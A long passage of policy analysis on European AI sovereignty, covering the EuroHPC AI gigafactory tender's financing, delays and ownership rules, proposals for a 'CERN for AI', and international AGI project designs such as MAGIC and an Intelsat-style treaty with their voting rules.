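Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC and on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. National contributions are also firm for the first phase and indicative for the second. A bank considering a loan to a large gigafactory can therefore count on only €400 million of a possible €2 billion in public purchases.

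The regulation allows public funding in two forms. The EU can contribute upfront to the equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the machines for at least five years, or it can promise to buy machine time and pay in instalments. Before the launch, EuroHPC planned to let bidders choose, but the tender provides for instalments over about five years, starting once the site is working.

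If a large gigafactory spent €1.2 billion on equipment for its first phase, the EU and the national governments would each buy roughly €200 million of machine time. Their combined payments would be about €20 million a quarter for twenty quarters, starting only after the consortium had raised the €1.2 billion and put up the building. This protects taxpayers if the project fails, but it makes the project harder to finance. It also leaves EuroHPC with a contract instead of the machines the other method would have given it, and a customer has a weaker claim on accelerators in an emergency than an owner does.

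National governments can still become owners by investing in a consortium, as Spain intends to. Its bid has two sites, in Catalonia and near Madrid, and would mobilise about €5 billion. The news agency Europa Press reports, in an article carried by Infobae, that private shareholders would have control with 51 per cent, while the Spanish state would hold 47.99 per cent and the Catalan government 1 per cent. Of the private shareholders, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS and Telefónica would hold 15.67 per cent each, and the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing 4 per cent. The Spanish government has authorised €719 million for its shareholding and a separate €300 million for EuroHPC to spend on services. The €300 million would cover Spain's matching payment for the first phase of a large gigafactory, but not the €1 billion needed to match the EU's maximum over both phases.

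### Delays

EuroHPC's guidance gave February 2026 as the earliest date for a tender. In June, EuroHPC told bidders to expect the tender in early July. It opened at the end of July, with bids due by 12 November.

On 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, unnamed sources told Europa Press that EuroHPC had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. Bidders for large public contracts often submit near the deadline, so the lack of bids in October does not prove that companies had lost interest. Many probably could not have submitted a complete bid, because EuroHPC accepts a proposal only if the host country has promised in writing to pay its share, and the annex that should have listed those promises was still blank in the specifications of 28 July.

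On 5 November, EuroHPC gave bidders for medium-scale gigafactories until 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the deadline for large ones at 3 December and, for technical reasons, required everyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid to enter it again. El Derecho, a Spanish legal publication, has since reported that the deadline for large gigafactories moved to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

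Some bidders are losing patience with the delays. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company, is building a data centre near Prague and hopes to expand it into a gigafactory. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, Jan Kavalírek, who works on the company's bid, complained that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. According to the same article, the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the present sum.

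EuroHPC still planned to choose the winners in early 2027. After signing, each consortium has up to 18 months to open its first phase, then up to a year to expand once the second phase begins. If a medium-scale consortium signed in spring 2027 and took all the time allowed, its site would open in late 2028 and reach full size in late 2029, provided the expansion money had arrived.

Construction could also cause delays. In its non-binding June presentation, EuroHPC proposed requiring a consortium to have built and operated at least one 5 MW AI facility in the previous three years. A large gigafactory at full size needs thirty times that power. The low requirement would let more European companies compete, but some would be attempting a project far larger than any they had built before.

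### What the public would get

Governments would buy computing services for both developing and using AI models. In the first contracts for large gigafactories, 60 per cent of the public machine time would go to researchers and developers, who could train or adapt models on it. The other 40 per cent would provide finished AI services, such as translation or a hosted language model, to public administrations and small companies. For medium-scale gigafactories, the split is half and half. EuroHPC can change these proportions in later contracts.

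The finished services may run on open or commercial models, and an American commercial model would still be exposed to a cut-off like the one in June.

The public share of machine time is proportional to the public contribution. At the maximum of 34 per cent, governments would have the equivalent of about 13,600 H100s in the first phase of a large gigafactory of the minimum size. About 8,200 of these, or about a third as many as JUPITER already has, would be for development work.

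Average shares of machine time understate what governments could do, because the time can be concentrated. A third of a machine for a year equals the whole machine for four months, and a large training run needs the whole machine. Under the specifications, if public authorities want to train a very large model, the operator must try to give them a single, undivided block of computing power with priority over other work. But the operator must do this only on a "best-efforts basis", as far as possible and by mutual agreement, so a commercial customer with a firm contract for the same weeks might well come first.

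Much of the public computing time would be free of charge, because the regulation gives free access to public bodies, small companies' innovation projects and EU-funded industrial research. EuroHPC's governing board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit, sets the access conditions and may write special rules for strategically important or security-related projects. The board could use that power to decide in advance who gets priority in an emergency, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

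### Ownership and American suppliers

The EU wants protection from foreign interference without excluding the foreign companies it still needs. Article 12b(3) of the regulation restricts or excludes companies from outside EuroHPC's participating states if their involvement would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. The Council of the European Union (2025) strengthened these safeguards while negotiating the law. Article 12b(3) also exempts, in principle, companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement on gigafactories or something similar.

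The tender uses that flexibility to admit companies from all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from states with various technology partnerships with the EU. EuroHPC says this is because Europe may not have everything needed to set up and run a gigafactory. Eligible countries include the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but not China.

Every project must have a coordinator, an EU company controlled by EU owners, that leads the consortium and signs the contracts. EuroHPC defines control broadly, so a foreign investor with a veto, a dominant position on the board or enough financial influence could disqualify the coordinator. The regulation sets a weaker rule for the company that hosts and runs the site, which need only be established in a member state. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would seem to qualify as the host, although the EU-controlled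 coordinator would still have to lead the project.

EuroHPC also expects bidders to keep the core systems under EU jurisdiction and beyond the reach of other countries' laws. The coordinator's or host's staff must do the critical technical work inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. Evaluators judge most of these promises when they score the bids. The eligibility conditions are narrower and mainly concern the coordinator's ownership and the site's location and size.

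The largest exception to the general sovereignty conditions is for "anchor customers", companies that reserve a large block of capacity and sell services from it. EuroHPC explicitly includes hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They may run their own services on their part of the site without meeting those conditions, although the operator must screen their end users as it screens everyone else's. The exception makes commercial sense because governments buy at most a third of the capacity and pay in arrears, so a consortium needs other large customers before a bank will lend to it, and few European companies could reserve tens of thousands of accelerators. But it could also let the companies that Europe wants to depend on less run much of a publicly supported European site.

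The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter to EuroHPC's board and the Commission on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, had pressed the issue in March. The forum supported the gigafactories and their stated aim of ensuring that Europeans did not depend solely on technology providers from outside the EU, but it was concerned about how EuroHPC would protect that aim when choosing the winners. The July tender partly addresses this concern with the European coordinator, but it also contains the exception for anchor customers.

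The EU also hopes to reduce its dependence on foreign software gradually. It expects each gigafactory to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software by the fourth year after opening. The public contracts run for about five years from opening, so an operator could rely on foreign software for most of that period. The EU asks even less on chips, where it encourages bidders to consider European designs in the second phase if these are good enough by then.

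Until then, the accelerators will probably be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip designers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to give the consortia what it calls seamless access to hardware. The letters, which followed from the trade deal between the EU and the United States, may help European buyers get scarce chips sooner, but they would not override a US export order. In the Czech bid, even the European supplier, the French computer maker Bull, would build its servers around Nvidia's chips, at a Czech factory belonging to Foxconn of Taiwan.

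The dependence on American processors might be written into the gigafactory contracts. In a presentation on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic, EuroHPC proposed that any consortium using American processors must ensure compliance "with any restrictions imposed by the USA" on their use in the gigafactory. EuroHPC also said on another slide that gigafactories must be immune to the extraterritorial laws of non-EU countries.

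The two demands are perhaps compatible if immunity means that no foreign authority may access the site's data and systems, and compliance means that the operator will not resell the chips or let prohibited customers use them. Such compliance would be a normal condition of buying controlled technology. But "any restrictions" is broad and could include restrictions that Washington has not yet devised. The slides had no legal force, and EuroHPC said that the final documents would prevail. If the signed contracts kept the clause, a European operator would be promising a European public body that it would comply with US restrictions on its machines.

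The risk from European governments themselves gets less attention in the documents. Each gigafactory would have a public governance body, with members from the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body would have to approve any change of ultimate ownership, move of critical assets out of the EU or significant change of purpose. The EU's courts would settle disputes over the contracts. These rules would help prevent a quiet sale to a foreign investor. But a host government could send police to the site and ignore the rules, at least for a while, and the other members would have to rely on a court in Luxembourg. Seven sites in seven countries give better protection than any of these rules, since no single government could seize them all.

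### The EUROPA model

A reserve also needs models. EU law allows EuroHPC to give free computing time on the AI factories and gigafactories to European projects that develop open frontier models, chosen through an EU-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge has a similar purpose. Its reported winner is EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian AI company Domyn. Governments had already written such a contest into the January regulation, before the American order.

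EUROPA reportedly has a cluster of about 6,000 chips. If these are comparable to the H100, the cluster is a quarter the size of JUPITER and 6 per cent of the minimum for a large gigafactory. A team with exclusive use of 6,000 modern accelerators for long enough can train a substantial model without waiting until 2028 for a gigafactory to open.

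## Proposals for a CERN for AI

In Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where more than twenty countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. European AI researchers had been asking for a CERN for AI for years, but most of them wanted a public laboratory that would house the machines and have its own scientists to develop models, rather than a set of privately built data centres.

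A CERN for AI could supply the models that the gigafactory plan lacks, along with people who can improve them. It would also concentrate models, machines and experts in very few places, and its members would have to trust whoever controlled those places.

### How CERN works

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, when Europe was losing many of its best physicists to the United States. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit its success to six features. Governments created it by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and secures its funding for decades. It takes only public money, and no company, single country or EU institution directs it. Each member sends a scientist and a political representative to the governing Council. CERN concentrates its equipment in one place, where researchers from all over Europe work for a time before taking home what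 they have learned.

Each member state has one vote in the Council, although contributions depend on national income and the largest members pay far more than the smallest. Governments commit to paying for at least seven years, after which they may in theory withdraw. Associate members and observers have fewer rights.

CERN's site straddles the border between Switzerland and France, and both countries have agreed to keep their officials out unless the laboratory consents. CERN has no force of its own to make them comply, but they have little reason to break the agreement, because a government that seized the accelerator would gain only an instrument for studying particles.

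The AI proposals would all pool resources as CERN does, but they differ on whether to copy its treaty, public funding, equal votes and single site.

### One name for several institutions

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds many overlapping and competing descriptions of what a CERN for AI would do, and sorts them into five concepts. It proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for judging how attractive an industry is. The forces are the pressure from existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. This approach requires specifying which concept is meant before assessing the value of a CERN for AI.

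CERN faces little commercial competition, since no company sells a rival collider. A public laboratory that trained large AI models would compete with OpenAI and Google and would probably buy most of its chips from Nvidia. It would also have to attract users who could download another developer's open-weight model for free. A laboratory that only studied AI safety would need fewer chips and no customers, but it would still have to outbid companies for staff.

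Some people use "CERN for AI" to mean a safety laboratory. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes the case for one, which rests on CERN's record of letting countries do together what none could do alone. Frazier concludes that an international body would suit research into AI risks better than a national or local one. Others use the term for something much larger, such as the merged frontier project that Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes for serious consideration.

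The European Commission has used the term most loosely, describing both the gigafactories and "AI for Science", largely a bundle of research grants, as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens reply that neither much resembles CERN and that the Commission is borrowing a popular idea while changing what it means. They are clearly right about the gigafactories, since private consortia would build them and commercial customers would use most of the capacity. The dispute matters because governments that believe they have already paid for a CERN for AI are less likely to pay for another.

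### One laboratory or many

In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS. Science|Business reports that EDIRAS would give academic researchers computing power, cloud storage, good data and training to speed up their work with AI. The advisers worried that private technology companies dominated AI research, but they did not propose competing with those companies in every area. A Commission official argued that Europe could lead in niches such as scientific tools instead of copying American chatbots.

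EDIRAS would be spread across Europe. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, said this would get every country involved, and that housing an institute in one place was outdated in the era of home working. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the consortium behind LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, added that most CERN scientists already work elsewhere and that expanding existing centres would be cheaper than building new ones. A Commission source said governments would struggle to agree on one location for something as sensitive as AI.

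The advisers did not specify a budget. According to the same source, the most likely path was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, followed by expansion from 2028.

Holger Hoos, a German AI professor, thought this far too modest. He helped to found CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE. He was its chair, and Morten Irgens its deputy chair, when they wrote their later attack on the Commission. CLAIRE wants a central facility that has supercomputers used only for AI and works on engineering, manufacturing and public administration as well as science. Hoos said that any project this ambitious needed "a visible focal point". He also feared that officials could set up a distributed institute cheaply by renaming existing programmes that did not work well.

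CLAIRE and euRobotics, a robotics association, asked for €100 billion over six years, or nearly €17 billion a year. CLAIRE's proposal also follows CERN's constitution more closely than any other, calling for a treaty, only public money, and independence from the European Commission.

CERN's own use of AI gives Hoos some support. Its AI strategy says that projects had sprung up across the organisation to meet local needs, and that without a common framework they did not scale well and risked duplicating one another. But neither side of this argument mentioned that distribution would prevent any single government from seizing the whole, as with the gigafactories. The parts might still be too small to train a large model, and the advisers did not design EDIRAS to compete with the leading firms in training one.

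### The €30 billion design

The most detailed plan is *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, which the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published in 2024. It proposes nine features: several research programmes at once, a very large supply of computing power, strong leadership, a dedicated hub for staff with separate hubs for machines, graded security, private partners, a flexible policy on open models, a system for sharing the benefits, and room for countries outside the EU. Some of these would suit any large research project, but the computing power and the rules about who controls the results set this plan apart.

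The laboratory would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors, and install them on at most five campuses. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and their itemised estimate comes to €31.5 billion.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
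| Networking | €5 billion | a percentage of the chip price |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 MW at €14 million per MW |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | maintenance and administration |

The energy figure looks too high, since an average load of 470 MW at that price would cost about €0.9 billion over three years, but the difference hardly changes the total. The estimate's age matters more, because Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips in 2024 to match what they expected leading companies to have by 2026. A laboratory that opened later would need more to reach frontier scale.

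They limit the campuses to five because spreading the machines across more sites would slow training too much. By their estimate, a campus with 40,000 superchips could train a model as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024. They accept that governments will be tempted to give every member a share of the machines, but they expect this would produce inferior models that few people would use.

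Juijn and colleagues advise the EU against trying to beat American companies at their own method, because those companies have more experience and better infrastructure. Instead of devoting all the laboratory's capacity to one model, they would divide it among three to ten programmes pursuing neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. One programme might combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, and another might build systems that researchers can mathematically prove safe. With equal shares, each programme would get between 20,000 and about 67,000 superchips. The laboratory could still train large general models to earn income and gain experience.

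The laboratory's focus on new kinds of AI suits a research institute, which needs only a few of its bets to succeed. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) says that even one success in ten should be enough. The focus is less suited to a reserve, because a ministry that has lost its American models needs something that works that week, and an unfinished kind of AI would not help it. The ministry would want the large models that the laboratory treats as a secondary task.

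Petropoulos and colleagues take the research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose projects led to the internet. After defending their plans during a three-month trial period, programme directors would have five to seven years of wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe. Those that had sensitive results or needed a stable team to train a large model would work inside the laboratory's secure central facility. At least a quarter of staff and computing resources would go to basic research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, because projects with quicker returns might otherwise take everything.

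### Law, money and members

Founding CERN by treaty took almost four and a half years by Seifert's count, from the speech that first proposed it in December 1949 to the last ratification. If the cost of frontier AI doubles every year, the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, it would rise more than twentyfold in that time. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore prefer a Joint Undertaking, a kind of research partnership that the EU can create by regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, without a new treaty. It can take public and private money, sell products and admit countries from outside the EU. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, compared six existing institutions for them and found this form the best fit.

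EuroHPC, which runs the gigafactory tender, is also a Joint Undertaking. Petropoulos and colleagues note that it was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it grew slowly, and according to EU auditors it had only 36 staff in 2023 and had trouble finding specialists. The AI laboratory would need 3,000 people. Petropoulos and colleagues blame hiring restrictions that EuroHPC need not have adopted, and they want the new body to pay competitive salaries. The repeated delays to the gigafactory tender also suggest that a body set up quickly can still take years to get machines built.

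Most of the initial money would come from firm commitments by the EU, national governments and selected companies. Juijn and colleagues considered joint borrowing by EU countries, as in the pandemic, and proposed that the laboratory pay for itself in the long run by licensing models, selling products and renting out spare machines. If the research failed, it could rent out most of its remaining machines too. That fallback is limited because AI chips last about four years on average and lose value as faster ones appear. The first €35 billion would not fund the laboratory for long, and Petropoulos and colleagues point to CERN's seven-year commitments as a model for later funding.

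The founders would include EU members, other countries in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have less access. Both might have to meet standards of democracy and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members.

A CERN for AI could exclude Switzerland, which hosts CERN, if it were set up as an EU Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC. Countries outside the EU take part in EuroHPC through their association with EU research programmes, which they can lose for reasons unrelated to research. In 2021 the EU refused Switzerland full participation in Horizon Europe after the Swiss government broke off talks on a broader agreement, and it readmitted the country only from 2025. Switzerland's place in a Joint Undertaking might likewise depend on its relations with the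 EU, whereas a treaty like CERN's would give it its own seat and vote.

### Secrets and releases

Juijn and colleagues divide the laboratory's work into two security tiers, using an existing five-level scale. The lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, covers research that the laboratory can share, and its security should stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, covers models with dangerous abilities and some defensive technology. A level 4 system can probably withstand most of the routine operations that the best state hacking agencies run on budgets of around $10 million. Only level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations, which have budgets of around $1 billion.

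A power trying to make its control of AI permanent would presumably treat a rival public laboratory as a top-priority target. Juijn and colleagues expect that the upper tier may need level 5 security later, as its work becomes more valuable. They also propose integrity tests for employees and a programme to catch insiders who might leak secrets.

Companies could help pay for the laboratory and turn its research into products, but they would only advise on its governance. Juijn and colleagues worry that some partners would sacrifice trustworthiness for speed and want leaders to guard against this. Petropoulos and colleagues would also let the laboratory refuse firms from member countries if they had worrying ties to governments it did not trust.

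Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways to release a model, depending on how dangerous it is. The laboratory would publish the weights of safer models for anyone to use. For models too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies in exchange for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them only over the internet.

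Keeping the strongest models inside the laboratory is a sensible answer to the risk of misuse, but those are the models a reserve most needs to have copied elsewhere. Published weights can survive the loss of the laboratory, and licensed weights can at least survive at several companies, but members would lose access to the strongest models, which they would miss most. A Portuguese hospital using one of these would depend on a service in another country, just as it would with an American model, although Portugal would have a vote on how the laboratory was run.

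### Where the comparison with CERN breaks down

CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Its members give up little by agreeing to this, since a result such as the mass of a particle is equally useful to all of them and has no military use. A leading AI model is commercially valuable, helps with hacking and intelligence work, and loses much of its value once competitors have a better one. Members of a shared AI laboratory would therefore have reasons to hide results, argue over access and take copies of its models home.

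Those conditions also undermine one of the features of CERN that Hoos and Irgens most admire, which is that visiting scientists spread its knowledge across Europe when they go home. Sharing knowledge from the secure part of an AI laboratory in this way would look like a leak.

An AI laboratory would also have to move faster than CERN. Physicists can plan a collider over decades because the particles they are looking for will still be there and no private company is likely to find them first. The AI laboratory would compete throughout its life with companies that can raise more money and change course in a week.

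Supporters have answers to these objections. They propose the security tiers and graded releases because they accept that the laboratory could not publish everything. They would offer governments a share of the income, perhaps through a shareholder system that benefits smaller countries while still rewarding larger investments. To address concerns about speed, they would look for better methods rather than follow the companies. Petropoulos and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that produced strong models with relatively modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer will not necessarily win. But they add that money and computing power still matter, and they keep the €30 billion budget.

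These answers are reasonable, but each makes the plan less like CERN. A laboratory with secret programmes, licensed products, high salaries and dividends would resemble a state-backed technology company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents for multinational development, and Airbus may be the closer match. European governments backed it to build aircraft that would compete with American ones, and customers were free to choose whether to buy them.

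### Dependence abroad and control at home

The proposals discuss dependence on foreign powers at length. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* quotes former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that Europe might become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad". Hoos and Irgens call Europe "a technological vassal of a few major US technology companies". Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "the EU could lose access to foreign advanced AI models completely", and compared this to losing electricity in the twentieth century. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to two advanced foreign models for a few weeks.

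Juijn and colleagues also advise against renting the machines from foreign cloud companies, because that would create the same dependence. Owning them would remove one way for a foreign government to stop the laboratory. But the chips Juijn and colleagues budget for would still be American, and a US order could halt replacements or later deliveries. Petropoulos and colleagues want some programmes to develop more efficient AI hardware, which might help in the long run. Until then, a laboratory cut off from new chips could keep using the ones it had, perhaps for four years if they lasted as long as the average.

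The plans focus much less on what the members might do to one another. Juijn and colleagues worry about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of a few technology executives, and they propose democratic oversight by governments as the remedy. That oversight works only while the governments are democratic and none of them controls the laboratory alone.

Petropoulos and colleagues would give the highest authority to a board of political representatives, one from each member state. The other members would have to approve each representative by a large majority, and the Commission might have a seat to break ties. Two boards of independent experts would advise the representatives and audit the laboratory. An executive director would run the laboratory day to day. The director could overrule and dismiss the other directors, but the representatives could replace the executive director. Several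 groups would therefore have a chance to notice and stop an abuse.

Votes could depend partly on how much each country invested, unlike in CERN's Council. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the exact formula open, but it could give one country a veto. If ten members shared half the votes equally and the other half in proportion to investment, a country that supplied 60 per cent of the money would have 5 + 30 = 35 per cent of the votes. If major decisions needed a two-thirds majority, it could block any of them alone, including the removal of an executive director who favoured that country.

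The same country might well be a host. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that hosts could pay extra, for instance by financing the infrastructure on their territory. A host that did so would gain votes as well as physical control of the machines.

The proposals include penalties for members that misbehave, which they say international institutions often lack. The other members could suspend a country's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expel it for passing on secrets or deliberately obstructing the laboratory. Expulsion would work against a member that only used the machines, but a government with the machines on its soil could keep the campus and order the staff to carry on. The governance and membership rules contain no safeguard for that case, such as keeping copies of the weights in other countries or requiring several members to use their access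 keys together.

The number of campuses affects safety as well as efficiency. A host that turned on its partners could take everything if there were only one campus, but only a fifth of the capacity if there were five equal ones. That fifth would still be 40,000 superchips, which is a lot of computing power, and the secure central facility might hold the most valuable models.

Petropoulos and colleagues expect the laboratory's own governance to change as AI grows more powerful. They propose a plan, written in advance, setting out which capabilities should trigger new checks. They mention changes such as wider security clearances, more vetting and more centralisation. Clearances and vetting might keep spies out, but more centralisation would leave a hostile host state, or a faction inside the laboratory, with fewer people to win over.

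## Proposals for one international frontier project under shared control

The European plans for a CERN for AI would build a separate project alongside the leading American developers. Other proposals would bring the leading state, or both leading states, into a single project and give the other members some say over it. A middle power that joined would have a share in frontier development rather than a reserve to fall back on, but it would depend on the member it most needed protection from.

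These proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions differ, but the term broadly means AI that can do almost any economically useful work at least as well as people. None of the proposals has been carried out yet.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most restrictive design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a certain size. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that training GPT-4 took twenty times that much compute. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 when the MAGIC paper was written.

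Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs and would check that other members did the same. In the longer run they would track accelerators and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would also lower the limit as better algorithms made small training runs more powerful.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because they think dangerous abilities could appear during training, so inspecting finished models would be too late. An institution with no competitors could stop training without falling behind. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models. If it failed, it would wait for new evidence before building anything stronger.

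Any country could join by treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as the first champions. Many countries would take part in the ban, but only vetted scientists would do the most advanced research, at a guarded site with no internet connection. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both powers. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb with about 130,000 people, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the same project, spied for the Soviet Union.

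Hausenloy and colleagues argue for the same institution in *Taking control* (2023). They describe it as the world's only AGI project and as a way to give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. But they set no voting rule and do not specify who would hold the model weights, so a prospective member cannot tell whether it could outvote the United States or China, or what it would keep if the project collapsed.

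Because the site is neutral, neither great power could simply send its own police into the building, but Singapore could. Singapore would be less able than the United States to use a stolen model to dominate the world, but also less able to resist a great power that demanded the model. If such a power obtained the model, no other country would have a lawful project of comparable strength.

### What Intelsat's members agreed

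In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill use Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global communications satellite system, as their precedent. They chose it because it gave US allies a real say while remaining acceptable to Washington.

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a worldwide satellite system because he wanted a quick success in the space race. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, which officials feared would serve only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under government influence, to build the system with other nations. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage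 in 1969, two years after the agreement's target but in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Members voted in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they expected to use the system. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent.) Newcomers could take up to 17 per cent between them, which would shrink everyone else's share in proportion. Even if they took all of it, the United States would still have 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, enough to win any ordinary vote alone.

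The Americans could not decide everything alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. But if members had not agreed after sixty days, the requirement on some of these matters fell to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could just supply. A united Europe could therefore delay the Americans on those matters but not stop them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

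In return, the United States accepted that members would later negotiate a permanent agreement, and it expected to lose influence when they did. That agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect in February 1973 and limited each governor on the board to 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive proposal needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. An American governor with 40 per cent could prevent a two-thirds majority but could not alone stop a proposal that nearly all the others supported. COMSAT also gave up managing the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

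Forethought explains that the Americans cared most about early decisions and that everyone expected their technical lead to shrink. An AI leader might instead expect its lead to grow, and would then have less reason to promise better terms later. A promise to renegotiate would also be worth less to the leader's partners if the leader could entrench itself first.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill based a draft treaty on the precedent. He describes the draft as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and only tentatively favours an international project.

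The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four make essential parts or equipment for the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants China to consider joining later.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, including non-members that had agreed not to train frontier models, and would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

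The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission for their own training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights.

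As with Intelsat, the first treaty would be interim. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The interim rules might therefore govern the years when a member would have the best chance of taking over.

### When votes decide, and when they do not

Suppose a decision needs a share q of the votes and one member holds a share s. That member can

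pass the decision alone if s ≥ q, and

block it alone if 1 − s < q.

Under MacAskill's treaty, the United States would have 52 per cent of the vote, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds, so the United States would need another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, which would be just enough if they all agreed. The United States could block any major decision alone, because blocking takes only a little over 33.3 per cent, and everyone else together would have at most 48 per cent.

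This assumes that all the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent for sale, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. If the project measured its majorities against that 77 per cent, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 per cent, enough for the United States to pass major decisions alone too. The same could happen at the start, before anyone had bought the remaining shares.

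MacAskill's summary includes a safeguard against this. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would also have to agree to major decisions, so the United States would always need at least five partners. But he left this condition out of the draft treaty. Negotiators would need to add it, or the American share could become a controlling one because companies had bought in.

Even a well-designed voting system may not stop the host government from overriding a decision. If the founders refused to deploy a new model, the American president could order its deployment anyway. If the model were running in Texas, both the company operating it and the local police would be American. The other founders could call the order illegal, stop their payments and withhold chip-making equipment, but none of these measures would immediately shut down the machines. The company's managers would have to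 choose between a treaty and their own government, which could prosecute them. Anthropic faced a milder version of that choice in June 2026 and obeyed the government within hours.

MacAskill foresees this danger. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres, and dividing the weights would stop any one country from using a stored copy alone. He does not discuss it, but the division would also let six founders unlock the weights without the United States. With half of the machines on their territory, they could keep the model running after an American takeover.

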